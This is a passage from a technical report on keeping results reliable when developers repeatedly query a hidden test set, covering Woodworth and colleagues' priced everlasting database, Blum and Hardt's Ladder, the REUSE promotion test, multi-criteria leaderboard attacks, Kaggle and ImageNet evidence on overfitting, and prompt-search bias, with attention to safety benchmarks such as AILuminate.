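Published scores come only from S. Until the round halts, developers learn nothing about T except that their models passed the check. T therefore remains as good as an unused sample, and with high probability all its scores are within τ/4 of the population scores. The error in a published score is then at most τ, with up to τ/4 from the error in T, τ/2 from the gap between S and T, and τ/4 from the noise.

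This argument holds even if developers have thoroughly overfitted S, and it would hold without noise. The noise makes the round last longer by delaying overfitting, which would halt the round. Developers could overfit S after a number of queries proportional to n if there were no noise, whereas with noise the number of adaptive queries needed grows roughly with n².

The noise is large enough that a published score reveals almost nothing about any one item, yet it is tiny compared with the margin of error, τ. The database has one other setting, β, which limits the probability that its guarantees fail. If the manager sets τ at 0.02, a margin of 2 points, and β at 0.05, S begins with about 228,000 items. One item can then change a model's score by at most 0.0004 percentage points, while the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.06 points, nearly 150 times as much.

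### Two prices

Every query has a low price, which falls over time. Query number i, counted across all users since the database opened, costs enough to buy

96/(τ²i)

new items. With τ at 0.02, that is 240,000/i.

When a round halts, the manager buys two new samples, each three times as large as the old ones, for a total of 6n items. If the income so far doesn't cover them, the user whose query caused the halt pays the difference, which is the high price. The manager then answers that query with the new samples and can release the old ones to the public.

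The low prices are enough as long as nobody adapts, because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/M grows like the logarithm of M, as does the amount of data that non-adaptive queries require. Woodworth and colleagues prove that if a round reaches its maximum number of queries, (β/4)·exp(nτ²/8), where β is that round's own smaller value, the revenue from the low prices is already enough to pay for the next round.

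The table gives the charges for τ = 0.02 and β = 0.05.

| | Items |
|---|---|
| Data needed to open the database | 456,766 |
| Price of query 1 | 240,000 |
| Price of query 100 | 2,400 |
| Price of query 10,000 | 24 |

The first round can answer up to 569 queries. By then, users have paid for 1.66 million items, more than the 1.37 million the second round needs. The second round can answer about 2.4 trillion queries, so if users did not adapt their queries, it would in practice never have to end.

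A halt is much more expensive. If query 10,000 halted the second round, the manager would need 4.11 million new items but would have money for only about 0.98 million. The user would have to pay for the other 3.13 million, on top of the usual 24.

If the developer who combines guessing models by majority vote arrived after 10,000 harmless queries, they would owe about 31,000 items in all for about 1,400 guessing models. The combined model would score about 1 point too high on S, which would give it a roughly even chance of failing the check. If it failed, the developer would owe another 3.1 million items, and the model would score about 50% on the new samples. A rich developer could afford this but couldn't get a false score published.

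As with a QPD, developers are meant to do their tuning elsewhere, and the released samples would help with that. After the first round, these samples make up a quarter of all the data collected so far, and their share approaches a third over later rounds. Developers who can't afford adaptive queries would benefit from data that others had paid for.

### The four guarantees

Woodworth and colleagues distinguish two kinds of user. A non-adaptive user makes queries that don't depend on any earlier result. An autonomous user is a person or group whose queries may depend on one another, but on nobody else's results. The database has four guarantees:

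- **Validity.** For any sequence of queries, however users choose them, the probability that every answer is within τ of the population score is at least 1 − β/2.
- **Self-sustainability.** For any sequence of queries, the charges pay for all the data the database will ever need, apart from the 36·ln(8/β)/τ² items it opens with.
- **Cost for non-adaptive users.** With probability at least 1 − β, a non-adaptive user who makes M queries pays for at most (96/τ²)(1 + ln M) items.
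- **Cost for autonomous users.** With probability at least 1 − β, an autonomous user who makes M queries pays for at most c₀·√M·ln²(M/β)/τ² items, where c₀ is a constant.

The first two guarantees hold even if the manager doesn't know who sent a query, whether two accounts belong to the same company, or whether a developer has read somebody else's results. This is a great advantage over limiting each user to a few submissions, which developers can evade by opening more accounts.

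The two cost guarantees depend on who counts as a user. Non-adaptive users avoid the high price because a model chosen without information from S will score about the same on S and T, however badly other people have overfitted S. But suppose one laboratory makes 50 adaptive queries and publishes the scores, and a second laboratory reads them before submitting a single model. The second laboratory is neither non-adaptive nor autonomous, so neither guarantee limits what it pays. Together, the two laboratories are an autonomous user with 51 queries, and the theorem limits their total cost but not each laboratory's share. The second laboratory's only query could be the one that halts the round. If every developer reads everyone else's results, the whole field becomes a single autonomous user.

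The validity guarantee also controls false discoveries. If the manager declares a gain only when a model's published score exceeds an established value by more than τ, the family-wise error rate (FWER) is at most β/2, even for adaptive queries.

### Why the theorem gives no usable budget

The database could charge non-adaptive users up to 1.35 million items for the first 100 queries, but it would charge only about 2,400 in total for 100 queries made after the first 10,000.

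For autonomous users, the limit is far too high to plan with. The proof gives it as

1,890·√M·ln²(16M²/β)/τ².

For 100 queries, with τ at 0.02 and β at 0.05, the formula gives about 10.6 billion items, whereas using new items for every query would take only about a million. The formula requires fewer items than that only after about 180 billion queries. It is useful for seeing how fast the cost grows, but not for estimating actual prices.

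The main reason is that the proof makes very cautious assumptions about how quickly developers could overfit S. It guarantees that an autonomous user is unlikely to halt a round if the user's queries in that round number no more than

n²τ⁴ / (175,760·ln²(8n²/β)).

In the first round, this comes to far less than one query. To cover 100 adaptive queries, S and T would need about 480 million items each. In practice the samples should last much longer, since the majority-vote attack needs about 1,400 models to threaten the second round. A cleverer attack might need fewer, and nobody has calculated how many models it would take in ordinary development.

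Even without the loose bound for adaptive users, the database is expensive compared with a QPD. On the 5,000-item benchmark described earlier, a developer could test for a 2-point gain over an established model by paying for about 810 new items. To be almost sure of detecting the same gain, the manager of an everlasting database would have to set τ at 0.005, because the difference between two models ranges from −1 to 1 and has to be rescaled to 0 to 1. The database would then start with 7.3 million items, and the first query would cost 3.84 million. The price wouldn't fall to 810 items until about the 4,700th query.

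An existing safety benchmark would be much too small to serve as the opening data. With AILuminate's 12,000 official prompts, the smallest margin of error the scheme would allow is about 12 percentage points, which is useless for judging violation rates near 0.1%.

### Reservations and a variant

Woodworth and colleagues acknowledge that the constants are large, and expect a tighter analysis and more refined prices to reduce them. They also point out that every answer has the same margin of error. This is wasteful for rare failures, because the score of a model that almost never fails varies little between samples. They suggest combining the database with methods from other researchers whose error depends on that variation.

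Another reservation is that the high price has no ceiling. The theorem limits an autonomous user's total bill, but one query can account for most of it, and the price of a halt tends to rise as the samples triple in size. A small developer might reasonably refuse to submit a model at an advertised price of 24 items if there were any risk of a bill for 3 million.

Woodworth and colleagues describe a variant that uses Thresholdout in each round. A query that fails the overfitting check uses up part of a budget and costs more, but the round continues. The manager can announce the higher price when the round begins. The limits on cost also apply to all adaptive queries, including those that depend on other people's results.

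In exchange, everyone pays more. The manager chooses a number p between 0 and 2/3, which sets how the cost is divided between non-adaptive and adaptive queries. For M non-adaptive and B adaptive queries, the costs grow as follows.

| p | Non-adaptive queries | Adaptive queries |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | (ln M)¹⁰ | B^0.59 |
| 1/3 | (ln M)³ | B |
| 1/2 | (ln M)² | B² |

At p = 1/3, the cost of adaptive queries grows as fast as it would if the manager used new items for each query. A lower p brings this growth closer to √B, but the charge to non-adaptive users then grows much faster. The variant also needs far more data at the start. With τ at 0.02 and β at 0.05, the conditions in the proof require about 40 billion items in each sample, even at the most favourable value of p.

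The last reservation is that the original scheme stops using its hidden samples whenever a round halts. Adding new items to the old ones, as a QPD does, would be more natural, but the proofs available in 2018 didn't cover a sample that grew while developers were adapting to it.

### Progress since 2018

*Adaptive Data Analysis for Growing Data* (Marchant and Rubinstein, 2024) gave the first guarantees for that case. It allows an analyst to make adaptive queries while items are still arriving, and to use earlier answers to decide when to ask. The amount of data required still grows with the square root of the number of queries, at least when queries come in batches and the final sample is a fixed multiple of the first. The paper builds on a tighter analysis of noisy answers than Woodworth and colleagues had. But it assumes the database's final size is set in advance, so the result doesn't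 directly cover a database that grows forever, and it doesn't include prices.

A larger improvement came in November 2026. The known methods for adaptive queries needed about √M/τ² items, while the lower bounds required only about √M/τ + 1/τ². *Adaptive Data Analysis and Adversarial Robustness on Insertion-Deletion Streams* (Gribelyuk, Lin and colleagues, 2026) closed this gap up to logarithmic factors, with a proof checked by computer in Lean. At τ = 0.02, the √M term in the number of items needed falls by a factor of about 50, ignoring logarithmic factors.

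Their method repairs a sample instead of replacing it. When a check shows that a sample's answer is wrong, the algorithm changes the weights of its items so that the sample's average moves towards the right answer. The sample used for the check also needs protection from overfitting, so another sample checks it in turn. The samples form several levels, and each level needs fewer corrections than the one below, so the upper levels can reveal less about their items.

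An everlasting database built on this method might halt less often and charge adaptive users less. Someone would first have to modify the method, because its √M term counts every query, whereas Woodworth and colleagues designed their database so that non-adaptive users wouldn't pay for other people's adaptation. The logarithmic factors also have no stated constants, so no one can yet use the new result to set prices.

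Nobody yet knows what real developers would pay. Woodworth and colleagues ran no experiments because, they said, there was no agreed account of what "typical" or "slightly adaptive" use would look like. Nobody appears to have published a trial of their prices since.

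## The case for restricting feedback instead of charging

Developers can fit their models to a hidden test set only by using what the operator tells them about their results. An operator who tells them less can therefore reuse the same items for longer, perhaps without charging anyone.

Kaggle, a company that hosts machine-learning competitions, has long done a mild version of this by limiting how often teams can submit and rounding the scores they see. The rounding gives almost no protection. Blum and Hardt (2015) calculated in *The Ladder* that scores rounded to five decimal places, Kaggle's usual practice, are precise enough for the majority-vote attack on any test set of up to ten billion items. They proposed a leaderboard that withholds far more information.

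### How the Ladder works

The operator of a Ladder fixes a step size and keeps track of a single number, the best score so far. Every submission goes through the same procedure:

1. The operator scores the model on the hidden items.
2. If the score beats the best so far by more than the step, the operator rounds it to a multiple of the step and publishes it as the new best.
3. Otherwise, the operator publishes the old best score again.

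Suppose the step is 2 points and the best score so far is 80%. A model that scores 82.7% raises the published score to 82%. A model that scores 81.5% and one that scores 60% both get the answer 80%.

The limits Hardt and Ullman proved apply to an operator who has to answer every query accurately. The Ladder only has to keep the best score accurate, which takes much less data. With a step of 2 points, the published score can rise only about 50 times between 0% and 100%, however many models developers submit. A list of when it rose, and to what value, therefore contains everything developers have learned from the test set.

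Blum and Hardt count the possible lists. With k submissions and a step of η, there are at most 2^B of them, where

B = (1/η + 2) · log₂(4k/η).

Each list leads an adaptive developer to one particular next model, so the concentration bound needs to cover only 2^B models. The margin of error depends on the logarithm of that number, which grows with log k here but with k when developers see exact scores.

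The constants in the proof are still large. To keep the published score within 5 points of the best population score, with 95% confidence, the proof requires about 280,000 items for 100 submissions and 410,000 for 10,000. Using new items for every submission would take about 166,000 items for 100 submissions and 26 million for 10,000. The guarantee therefore saves items only over a long series of submissions.

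It also improves slowly with more data. Halving the error takes eight times as many items, compared with four times for an ordinary average. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (2017) adds random noise to the method and reduces the factor from eight to about 5.7.

In practice, the Ladder does better than its guarantee. Blum and Hardt recommend a version that automatically sets the step to one standard error of the difference between the new model and the best so far. For the developer with 101 guessing models and 1,000 questions, the step would be about 2.2 points. On average, only about two of the 101 models would get a published score of their own, too few for a majority vote to gain anything. The best published score would still be about 3 points too high because it belongs to a lucky guesser, but that is less than the 10-point error the vote had produced. Blum and Hardt found a similar result in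 a simulation with 4,000 hidden labels.

They also replayed 1,785 real submissions by 200 teams to a Kaggle competition on photo quality. The Ladder changed the order of only two of the top ten in the final ranking and three in the public one, and none of the changes was statistically significant. This suggests the rule does little damage to a ranking. We can infer less about the benefit, because the competition had hardly any overfitting to prevent. The teams had also developed their models using Kaggle's full scores.

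### What most developers would not learn

Under the Ladder, most submitters learn only that their model is not clearly better than the best so far. They can't tell whether it is 1 point behind or 20, or whether their latest change helped. The leaderboard doesn't register a real improvement smaller than the step until later improvements bring the total gain above the step.

The operator can soften this by running a separate Ladder for each team, so that every team sees its own best score. But a team with several accounts would then get several sets of answers. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of items needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts, so 50 accounts would require about 50 times as many items as one. Blum and Hardt offer a stricter alternative that runs one Ladder for each place in the ranking and doesn't depend on who owns which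 account.

Developers may be able to manage with very little feedback. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, tested this with AI agents that repeatedly rewrote a program for training a model. After each attempt, an agent learned only whether the new model beat its best so far. Across eight datasets, including image classification and language modelling, agents with this one-bit feedback did at least as well as agents that saw full scores. The agents also had all the training data, though, and could judge much of their progress from that.

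Even one bit of feedback per submission makes the guarantees on later scores less precise. With 5,000 hidden items and at most 50 submissions, Bertran and colleagues can guarantee the first model's score to within 2.4 points, but the seventh record-setting score only to within 4.7.

Withholding scores does more harm on a safety benchmark than in a competition, because a competition is held to pick a winner, while people consult a safety benchmark to find out whether a particular chatbot is safe enough to use. If a company's new release is more dangerous than its last one, a Ladder would keep showing the old score.

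### Counting every possible history

An accurate best score doesn't guarantee that each new record is a real improvement, because the margin of error may be wider than the gain. Sun and colleagues designed REUSE (Risk-controlled Evaluation Under Sequential Evolution) to provide that guarantee. With 95% probability, every model that REUSE promotes in a whole series is better than the model it replaces.

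In each round, a developer submits up to K candidates. The operator compares each one with the current best model on the same hidden items, then promotes one candidate or rejects them all. The developer learns only this decision.

The comparison uses the items on which exactly one of the two models is right. A candidate that is no better than the current model should get at most half of these right on average, so the operator calculates the probability that a fair coin would do at least as well. If that probability is low enough, the candidate passes. When several pass, the operator promotes the one with the largest gain.

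To see how the method handles adaptive queries, suppose a developer submits one candidate model per round and is about to submit the third. The first two decisions could have gone four ways: two rejections, two promotions, or one of each in either order. The developer would build a particular third model for each history, and could in principle have specified all four models before the operator drew the hidden items. So an ordinary significance test is valid for each one. The developer will submit only one of the four, but the operator can cover every case by dividing the permitted error among them.

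The same count works for any round t. If p of the first t − 1 rounds ended in a promotion, there are C(t − 1, p) ways to choose which rounds those were. Each promotion could have gone to any of K candidates, and round t tests K more, so there are C(t − 1, p) · K^(p+1) possible comparisons.

Sun and colleagues give round t a share of 1/[t(t + 1)] of the total error α, and give each number of earlier promotions a share of 1/[(p + 1)(p + 2)] of that. Each of these two series of shares adds up to 1 if it continues forever. The error allowed for one comparison is therefore

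δ(t, p) = α / [t(t + 1) · (p + 1)(p + 2) · C(t − 1, p) · K^(p+1)].

The sum of these amounts over every round, history and candidate can't exceed α. The operator uses half of δ for the test and half for a lower limit on the size of the gain, which stays secret during the search.

### The experiment with 200 rounds

Sun and colleagues tried REUSE in the experiment described earlier, in which a language model spent 200 rounds improving a data-classification program. With 2,000 hidden examples, the simple rule of keeping the best-scoring change had made 75 false promotions in 30 runs. REUSE made 97 promotions, none of them false. The final programs improved by almost the same amount on average, 7.04 points with the simple rule and 7.02 with REUSE. With 10,000 hidden examples, the simple rule made 71 false promotions and REUSE again made none.

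REUSE did so well largely because it rarely used the hidden examples. It first screened changes on a separate practice set of 20,000 examples and combined the promising ones, so it used the hidden set only about four times per run. Sun and colleagues also ran a variant that tested one candidate on the hidden set in every round. That variant made no false promotions either, but with 2,000 examples it made only one promotion per run.

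The practice set couldn't fully replace the hidden test. In a further trial, the researchers cut the practice set to 500 examples and let weaker candidates proceed to a hidden test of 10,000 examples. REUSE rejected all nine candidates that brought no improvement. When the researchers promoted every submission without a test, they made six false promotions in ten runs.

Using only the 2,000 hidden examples, the best lower limit the operator could prove on the program's total improvement averaged 3.1 points, less than half of the actual 7.0. All of these results come from one task, predicting forest type from map data, and one developer, whose practice data in the main runs was at least twice the size of the hidden data.

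### What a verdict costs in items

REUSE charges nothing for a test, but developers pay in another way, because each candidate must clear a higher bar than the last. If two models disagree on a share d of the items, the smallest gain that REUSE can reliably detect with n items is about

√(2d · ln(2/δ) / n).

The table applies this formula to a benchmark with 5,000 items, a disagreement rate of 20%, one candidate per round and a total error of 5%. A model with exactly the gain shown would pass roughly 65% to 75% of the time.

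| Submission | Earlier promotions | Smallest detectable gain | Items needed to keep the first threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0 | 2.0 points | 5,000 |
| 10th | 1 | 3.1 points | 12,200 |
| 100th | 0 | 3.3 points | 13,400 |
| 100th | 10 | 6.2 points | 47,500 |

Promotions raise the bar much more than rejections do. After 99 straight rejections there is only one possible history, but ten promotions could be arranged among 99 rounds in about 16 trillion ways. But if each promotion adds at least 2 points, there can be at most 50 of them, which is also why the Ladder needs so little data.

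Any rule of this general kind must raise the bar. Sun and colleagues describe a developer who sees only verdicts and adds a random quirk to each small, genuine improvement. By adjusting the size of the improvement, the developer can ensure that a model passes only if its quirk helps on the hidden items. After enough promotions, the developer submits a model with all the lucky quirks and no genuine improvement. This model will almost certainly pass unless the bar has risen about as steeply as it does in REUSE. The proof covers a broad class of threshold rules, but not every possible pass/fail test.

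The rising bar is especially hard to meet when failures are rare. To earn the first promotion, a candidate must fix at least eight of the current model's failures without adding any. At the hundredth submission, after ten promotions, a candidate must fix at least 70. A model with a violation rate of 0.5% fails only about 60 of AILuminate's 12,000 official prompts, so even a perfect model could not replace it at that point.

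### Verdicts in a quality-preserving database

A QPD also tells developers only whether a result is significant. This suggests its manager could protect it against adaptive queries by counting histories, as REUSE does. Neither Aharoni and Rosset nor Sun and colleagues propose this, so it is an inference from their methods.

Under plain alpha spending, the price of a test depends only on the request and the number of items in the database, so developers can't learn anything about the test data from it beyond what earlier verdicts revealed. Each verdict at most doubles the number of possible histories. The manager could allow for this by running the second test at half the level the developer paid for, the third at a quarter, and so on. The total chance of a false discovery would then stay below 5% even if developers built their models in response to the verdicts.

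With this protection, tests would require more new items. On the 5,000-item benchmark described earlier, the second test for a 2-point gain would require about 1,140 new items instead of 710, and the third about 1,450 instead of 620.

A fixed test set also needs extra items for this protection. REUSE needs about 16,500 items to detect a 2-point gain with a power of 0.9 at the tenth submission, after one promotion. The ordinary QPD reached the same power in its tenth test with about 10,060 items, but didn't allow for adaptation.

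Restricting feedback and charging for tests can therefore work together. Giving developers only verdicts limits how much they can adapt, and the payments supply the items that keep small gains detectable. The combination would fail if developers learned anything else about the hidden items, such as scores on each type of task.

### When there are many ways to be best

Most language model benchmarks report results on several tasks or criteria. Allouah and Duchi proved that the Ladder loses its advantage if there are enough criteria and users can weight them as they like.

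Suppose a safety benchmark covers two hazards and reports the share of unsafe answers on each, so lower scores are better. It tests three models in turn, with numbers from an example by Allouah and Duchi.

| Model | Unsafe answers, hazard 1 | Unsafe answers, hazard 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 90% | 50% |
| B | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| C | 90% | 10% | 50% |

If only the average counts, B sets a record and C doesn't, so a Ladder would reveal nothing new about C. But a user who cares only about hazard 2 would rank C first, 30 points ahead of B. Each of the three models is therefore the best so far under some weighting when it arrives, so the operator has to release information about all of them.

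Frontier capacity is the largest number of models that can arrive in sequence, each beating all earlier ones by a fixed margin under some permitted weighting of the criteria. With a single score from 0 to 100 and a margin of 5 points, the capacity is 21, because the record can improve at most 20 times after the first model. If any weighting is permitted, the capacity can grow exponentially with the number of criteria.

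When the capacity is large, a developer can get around the Ladder by designing each submission to be the best under some weighting and building into it a question about the hidden items. The operator has to answer the question to report the best score accurately. When the number of criteria is fixed, the data needed still grows only with log k, where k is the number of submissions. But once there are about log k criteria, the capacity is large enough for k such questions, and the data needed grows with √k, as it does when an operator answers every adaptive query.

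Reporting only the winner's name doesn't solve the problem. The developer can submit two models that differ only in that one contains the unknown quantity and the other a known value. The winner's name shows which value is larger, and a few more comparisons narrow down the unknown quantity. The cap on promotions that helps REUSE is also much weaker if a model can win promotion under any weighting.

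Allouah and Duchi tested the danger on archived results from four language-model benchmarks, each with five to ten criteria. They simulated an attacker who submitted thousands of artificial models, then used the feedback to build one final model. With multi-criteria feedback, the attacker saw a model's task scores only if no earlier model had matched or beaten it on every task. With single-score feedback, the attacker saw a model's overall score only if it set a new record. A false winner is a final model that ranked first on the reused items but not on separate ones.

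| Benchmark | False winners, several criteria | False winners, single score |
|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 93.2% | 56.0% |
| LiveBench | 88.4% | 76.0% |
| HELM Lite | 99.2% | 0.8% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 100% | 61.2% |
| Average | 95.2% | 48.5% |

In none of the trials did the final model rank first on the separate items.

The single-score results are poor partly because that rule released every new record, however small the gain, whereas a Ladder requires a clear margin. With a margin of half a point on HELM Capabilities, the rate of false winners fell from 56.0% to 8.4% for a single score, but only from 93.2% to 66.8% for several criteria. Larger margins reduced both rates further but began to hide real improvements.

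The attacker was far more determined than an ordinary developer, making 2,048 submissions to LiveBench and 32,768 to each of the other benchmarks. Allouah and Duchi do not establish how often ordinary development causes the same errors.

One proposed remedy, the Frontier Ladder, releases a model's scores, with added noise, only if the model is clearly the best under some permitted weighting of the criteria. It needs little data when the frontier capacity is small, but the √k scaling still applies when there are many criteria and the weightings are unrestricted.

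### Safety benchmarks with many hazards

AILuminate covers 12 hazards, more than any of the four benchmarks in the attack, and its users have good reasons to weight those hazards differently. A school choosing a chatbot may care most about self-harm, while a bank may care more about privacy. If an operator publishes every model's score on every hazard, anyone can calculate a ranking for any weighting, and developers can respond to all of those rankings.

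An operator could limit the damage by allowing comparisons on only one hazard at a time. For 12 hazards and a margin of 5 points, the frontier capacity would be 241 and would grow only in proportion to the number of hazards. But as Allouah and Duchi point out, restricting comparisons leaves some users unable to compare models on what matters to them. The school and the bank could each look up the best model for their main concern, but not the model that best balances several concerns.

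Replacing scores with verdicts would help less on a benchmark that reports 12 hazards separately than on one with a single score. A pass or fail on each hazard allows 4,096 possible outcomes, while a single verdict allows two. If an operator counted histories as REUSE does, each submission could add up to 12 times as much to the logarithm of the count as a single verdict would, and the number of items needed grows with that logarithm.

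Reporting only an overall verdict would avoid this, but a model could pass while becoming more dangerous on one hazard. The operator would then have to withhold the result for that hazard from the developer, who could fix the problem, and from the model's users.

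## The view that reuse does little harm in practice

Charging for tests and withholding scores both burden developers, and those burdens are worthwhile only if reused test sets often mislead people. Many machine-learning researchers doubt that they do. Thousands of people have reused some benchmarks for years, and better models still seem to score higher on them.

In practice, reuse does far less harm than it could in the worst case. In a Kaggle speech recognition competition, teams made 24,263 submissions and saw their scores on 3,171 test items. If the items had been yes-or-no questions, a majority vote of that many guessing models would have scored about 99% on them and 50% on new ones. But when Roelofs and colleagues checked the best-scoring tenth of the real submissions against items Kaggle had held back, the scores differed by only about 1 point, and the submissions did slightly better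 on the held-back items.

### New images for old benchmarks

The best-known evidence comes from image classification. In CIFAR-10, models sort tiny pictures into ten classes, such as frogs and trucks, while ImageNet has larger photos and 1,000 classes. Anyone could download both test sets, and by 2019 researchers had been competing on them for almost ten years.

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for CIFAR-10 (2,000 images) and ImageNet (10,000 images). They took the images from the original sources, copied the original labelling instructions and tested models from a decade of research. Every model was less accurate on the new images, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet, but the models' ranking hardly changed.

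| Model | Old test | New test | Loss on the bell-curve scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10: best model | 98.4% | 95.5% | 0.45 |
| CIFAR-10: VGG | 93.0% | 84.9% | 0.44 |
| CIFAR-10: random features | 85.6% | 73.1% | 0.45 |
| ImageNet: top model on the old test | 82.9% | 72.2% | 0.36 |
| ImageNet: AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 0.31 |

The fall in scores doesn't show that developers had overfitted. Recht and colleagues divide it into adaptation to the old images, a difference in difficulty between the old and new images, and sampling error, which accounts for only about 1 point. The later models kept or extended their leads on the new images, although adaptation should have hurt them most because their developers had seen the most earlier results. On CIFAR-10, the best model's lead over VGG grew from 5.4 points on the old test to 10.6 points on the new one.

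A harder test alone would produce this pattern. Recht and colleagues sketch a simple model in which each image has a difficulty and each classifier has a skill. If all the images become harder by the same amount, every score moves down a standard bell curve by the same distance. The last column of the table gives that distance, calculated from the published scores. On CIFAR-10 it is almost identical for the three classifiers, so by this measure the oldest method lost about as much as the newest.

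On ImageNet, the top model's accuracy fell about 1.5 points more than AlexNet's on the new test. The difference might come from adaptation, from the luck that helped the model rank first, or from a wider spread of difficulty among the new images.

Recht and colleagues also showed that the choice of images can easily change scores. Paid workers had looked at candidate photos for ImageNet and selected the ones that showed a given class. Average accuracy fell by 11.8 points when the researchers used photos that workers had selected about as often as the original ones, but rose by 2.1 points when they used the most frequently selected photos, even though all the photos had correct labels.

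The experiment does not rule out that adaptation lowered every model's score by about the same amount, which would not affect the order. To test this, researchers would need a second test set drawn at random from the same pool as the first. The experiment also provides little evidence about models with similar scores, because the ImageNet models ranged from 21% to 83% on the old test. On the new images, the top model fell to third and the fourth rose to first, though both scored 72.2%.

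### The Kaggle competitions

Kaggle competitions have the second test set that the image benchmarks lacked. Kaggle usually splits a competition's test items at random into a public part, used for the live leaderboard, and a private part, used for the final ranking. Roelofs and colleagues analysed 120 classification competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions.

They looked most closely at the 34 competitions scored by accuracy. In most of these, the average public score was within 2 points of the average private score, and fell below it about as often as above it. Five competitions had larger gaps, but each had another flaw. One had not divided its items at random, one had taken all its test data from seven people, and three had a public or private part of 90 to 209 items.

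A closer look revealed signs of overfitting. In a competition on predicting insurance purchases, the public scores of the top tenth of submissions were about 1 point too high. In many competitions, the gaps between public and private scores were also larger than chance would predict. This was most common among the top submissions and least common among each team's first submission. Adaptation would produce this pattern, though selecting submissions for their high scores would also contribute to it.

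Roelofs and colleagues conclude that overfitting was not a significant danger in these competitions, and question whether limits on reuse make results more reliable. They suggest a minimum of 10,000 test items. AILuminate's 12,000 official prompts would meet that minimum, but its 1,000 prompts per hazard would not.

The Kaggle results are the strongest evidence that reuse is mostly harmless, because randomly splitting the items into public and private sets removes differences in difficulty. However, Kaggle teams have a reason to avoid overfitting the public items, since they know the winner is chosen by performance on the private ones. Developers using an ordinary benchmark don't have that reason, because they advertise their scores on the reused items.

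### Why developers overfit less than they could

Suppose a developer makes 100 changes to a model and tests each on the same 10,000 items. None of the changes makes the model better or worse, but each alters the result on a different 1% of the items, so the score moves by chance, with a standard error of 0.1 points. A developer who keeps every change that raises the score will gain about 0.04 points per change tested, or 4 points in total.

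Real developers gain less partly because models are similar to one another. If each change altered the results on 10% of the items, it would add roughly three times as much luck. Mania and colleagues proved that the agreement they found among ImageNet models limits overfitting.

Developers may also ignore most of the feedback. In the example, a developer who keeps only changes that raise the score by at least 0.2 points, or two standard errors, will gain about 0.5 points from luck instead of 4. Blum and Hardt suggested that the research community works roughly like an informal Ladder, because researchers build on clear records and disregard everything else. Allouah and Duchi showed that this protection weakens when a benchmark has many criteria and therefore many ways to set a record.

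Having many classes also helps. A wrong answer to a yes-or-no question reveals the right one, which is why the majority-vote attack works, but a wrong answer on ImageNet leaves 999 possibilities. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) studied overfitting from the automatic tuning of a model's settings and found results consistent with this theory. About 60% of the tuning runs it studied showed no such overfitting. The number of classes probably gives little protection on a safety benchmark, because developers already know that the right outcome is a safe response, and only the prompts are secret.

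The newest explanation is that successful strategies can be described briefly. A developer may see hundreds of scores, but the resulting strategy is often a list of familiar choices about the model's type, size and training. A strategy that can be described in a few words can't contain much information about particular test items.

Bertran and colleagues tested this with AI agents on the eight datasets from their one-bit experiment. One agent improved a model over up to several hundred rounds, seeing the model's full score each time. Another summarised the strategy in at most 32 tokens (words or parts of words). A third tried to rebuild the model from only the summary and the training data. The rebuilt model matched the original to within 5% in 38 of 41 cases.

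The researchers then deliberately caused overfitting by giving agents the validation examples and telling them to maximise the score above all else. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the models did more than 10% better on those examples than on separate data. Agents working from 128-token summaries failed to match any of these 38 results, and also failed to match 6 of the other 64.

A short description seems to filter out overfitting, but the formal guarantee is weak. With 5,000 test items and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a 32-token summary guarantees the rebuilt model's score only to within about 20 points. The agents also worked alone, whereas developers on a public leaderboard learn from one another's results.

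### Why the reassurance may not carry over to language models

Moritz Hardt, one of the Ladder's designers, brings much of this research together in his book *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Hardt, 2026). He argues that the main scientific product of benchmarks is the ranking of models, because rankings, unlike scores, carry over to new data. An essay of the same title, published by the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, describes ImageNot, a dataset that researchers built from noisy web data and made as unlike ImageNet as they could. When they trained the main model designs of the ImageNet era on it from scratch, the models ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

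Even a perfectly stable ranking would not be enough for a safety benchmark that awards grades. If a new set of AILuminate prompts were slightly harder, every chatbot could lose the top grade while their ranking stayed the same.

Hardt doesn't expect the stability of older benchmark rankings to extend to language models. Nobody outside the companies knows what their models were trained on, so a weaker model may score higher because it was trained more on similar tasks. One remedy is to give every model the same task-specific training before the test. Many language-model benchmarks also combine several tasks into one ranking, and adding a few weak models can then change the order of the top models.

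When scores are close, the top-ranked model may also not be the best one. *The Leaderboard Lottery*, a 2026 paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, used data modelled on six tasks from the Open LLM Leaderboard and found that the top-ranked model was truly the best between 0% and 58% of the time when the test prompts were redrawn. The error comes from selecting the highest scorer when scores are noisy. No one had adapted a model to the prompts, so restricting feedback would not have helped.

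As a remedy, *The Leaderboard Lottery* proposes publishing a set of models that contains the truly best one with 95% probability. Suppose a leader has 50 rivals on a test of 1,000 items, and any two models get different results on 20% of them. With a Bonferroni correction, a model stays in the set if it is within about 4.4 points of the leader. The paper calculates its margin by repeatedly resampling the items, which accounts for the mistakes that models share. Its sets contained 8 to 35 models. An operator can calculate such a set from existing results without revealing any items.

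### The winner's curse in prompt search

Developers often improve a language model's results by searching for a better prompt instead of changing the model. If they try many prompts and report the best score, that score tends to be too high, a bias statisticians call the winner's curse.

*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect with 11 open models on mathematics and law questions. Two automatic methods searched for good prompts on one set of questions, and the researchers scored the resulting shortlists on another. The best prompt's score averaged 1.0 to 3.1 points above the researchers' reference value, depending on the subject and search method.

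Their alternative, SIREN, splits the second set of questions in half ten times. Each time, it uses one half to set the weight of each shortlisted prompt and scores the prompts on the other half. It then averages the results. SIREN's average error was at most 0.2 points. It also correctly identified whether the search had beaten the default prompt in 167 of 176 comparisons, against 109 for the best prompt's score.

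Not all of the 1.0 to 3.1 points is a false gain. SIREN's reference value is for a mixture of all the shortlisted prompts, weighted almost equally, so a prompt that scores 35% gets only about 5% more weight than one that scores 30%. The best prompt may really be better than this mixture.

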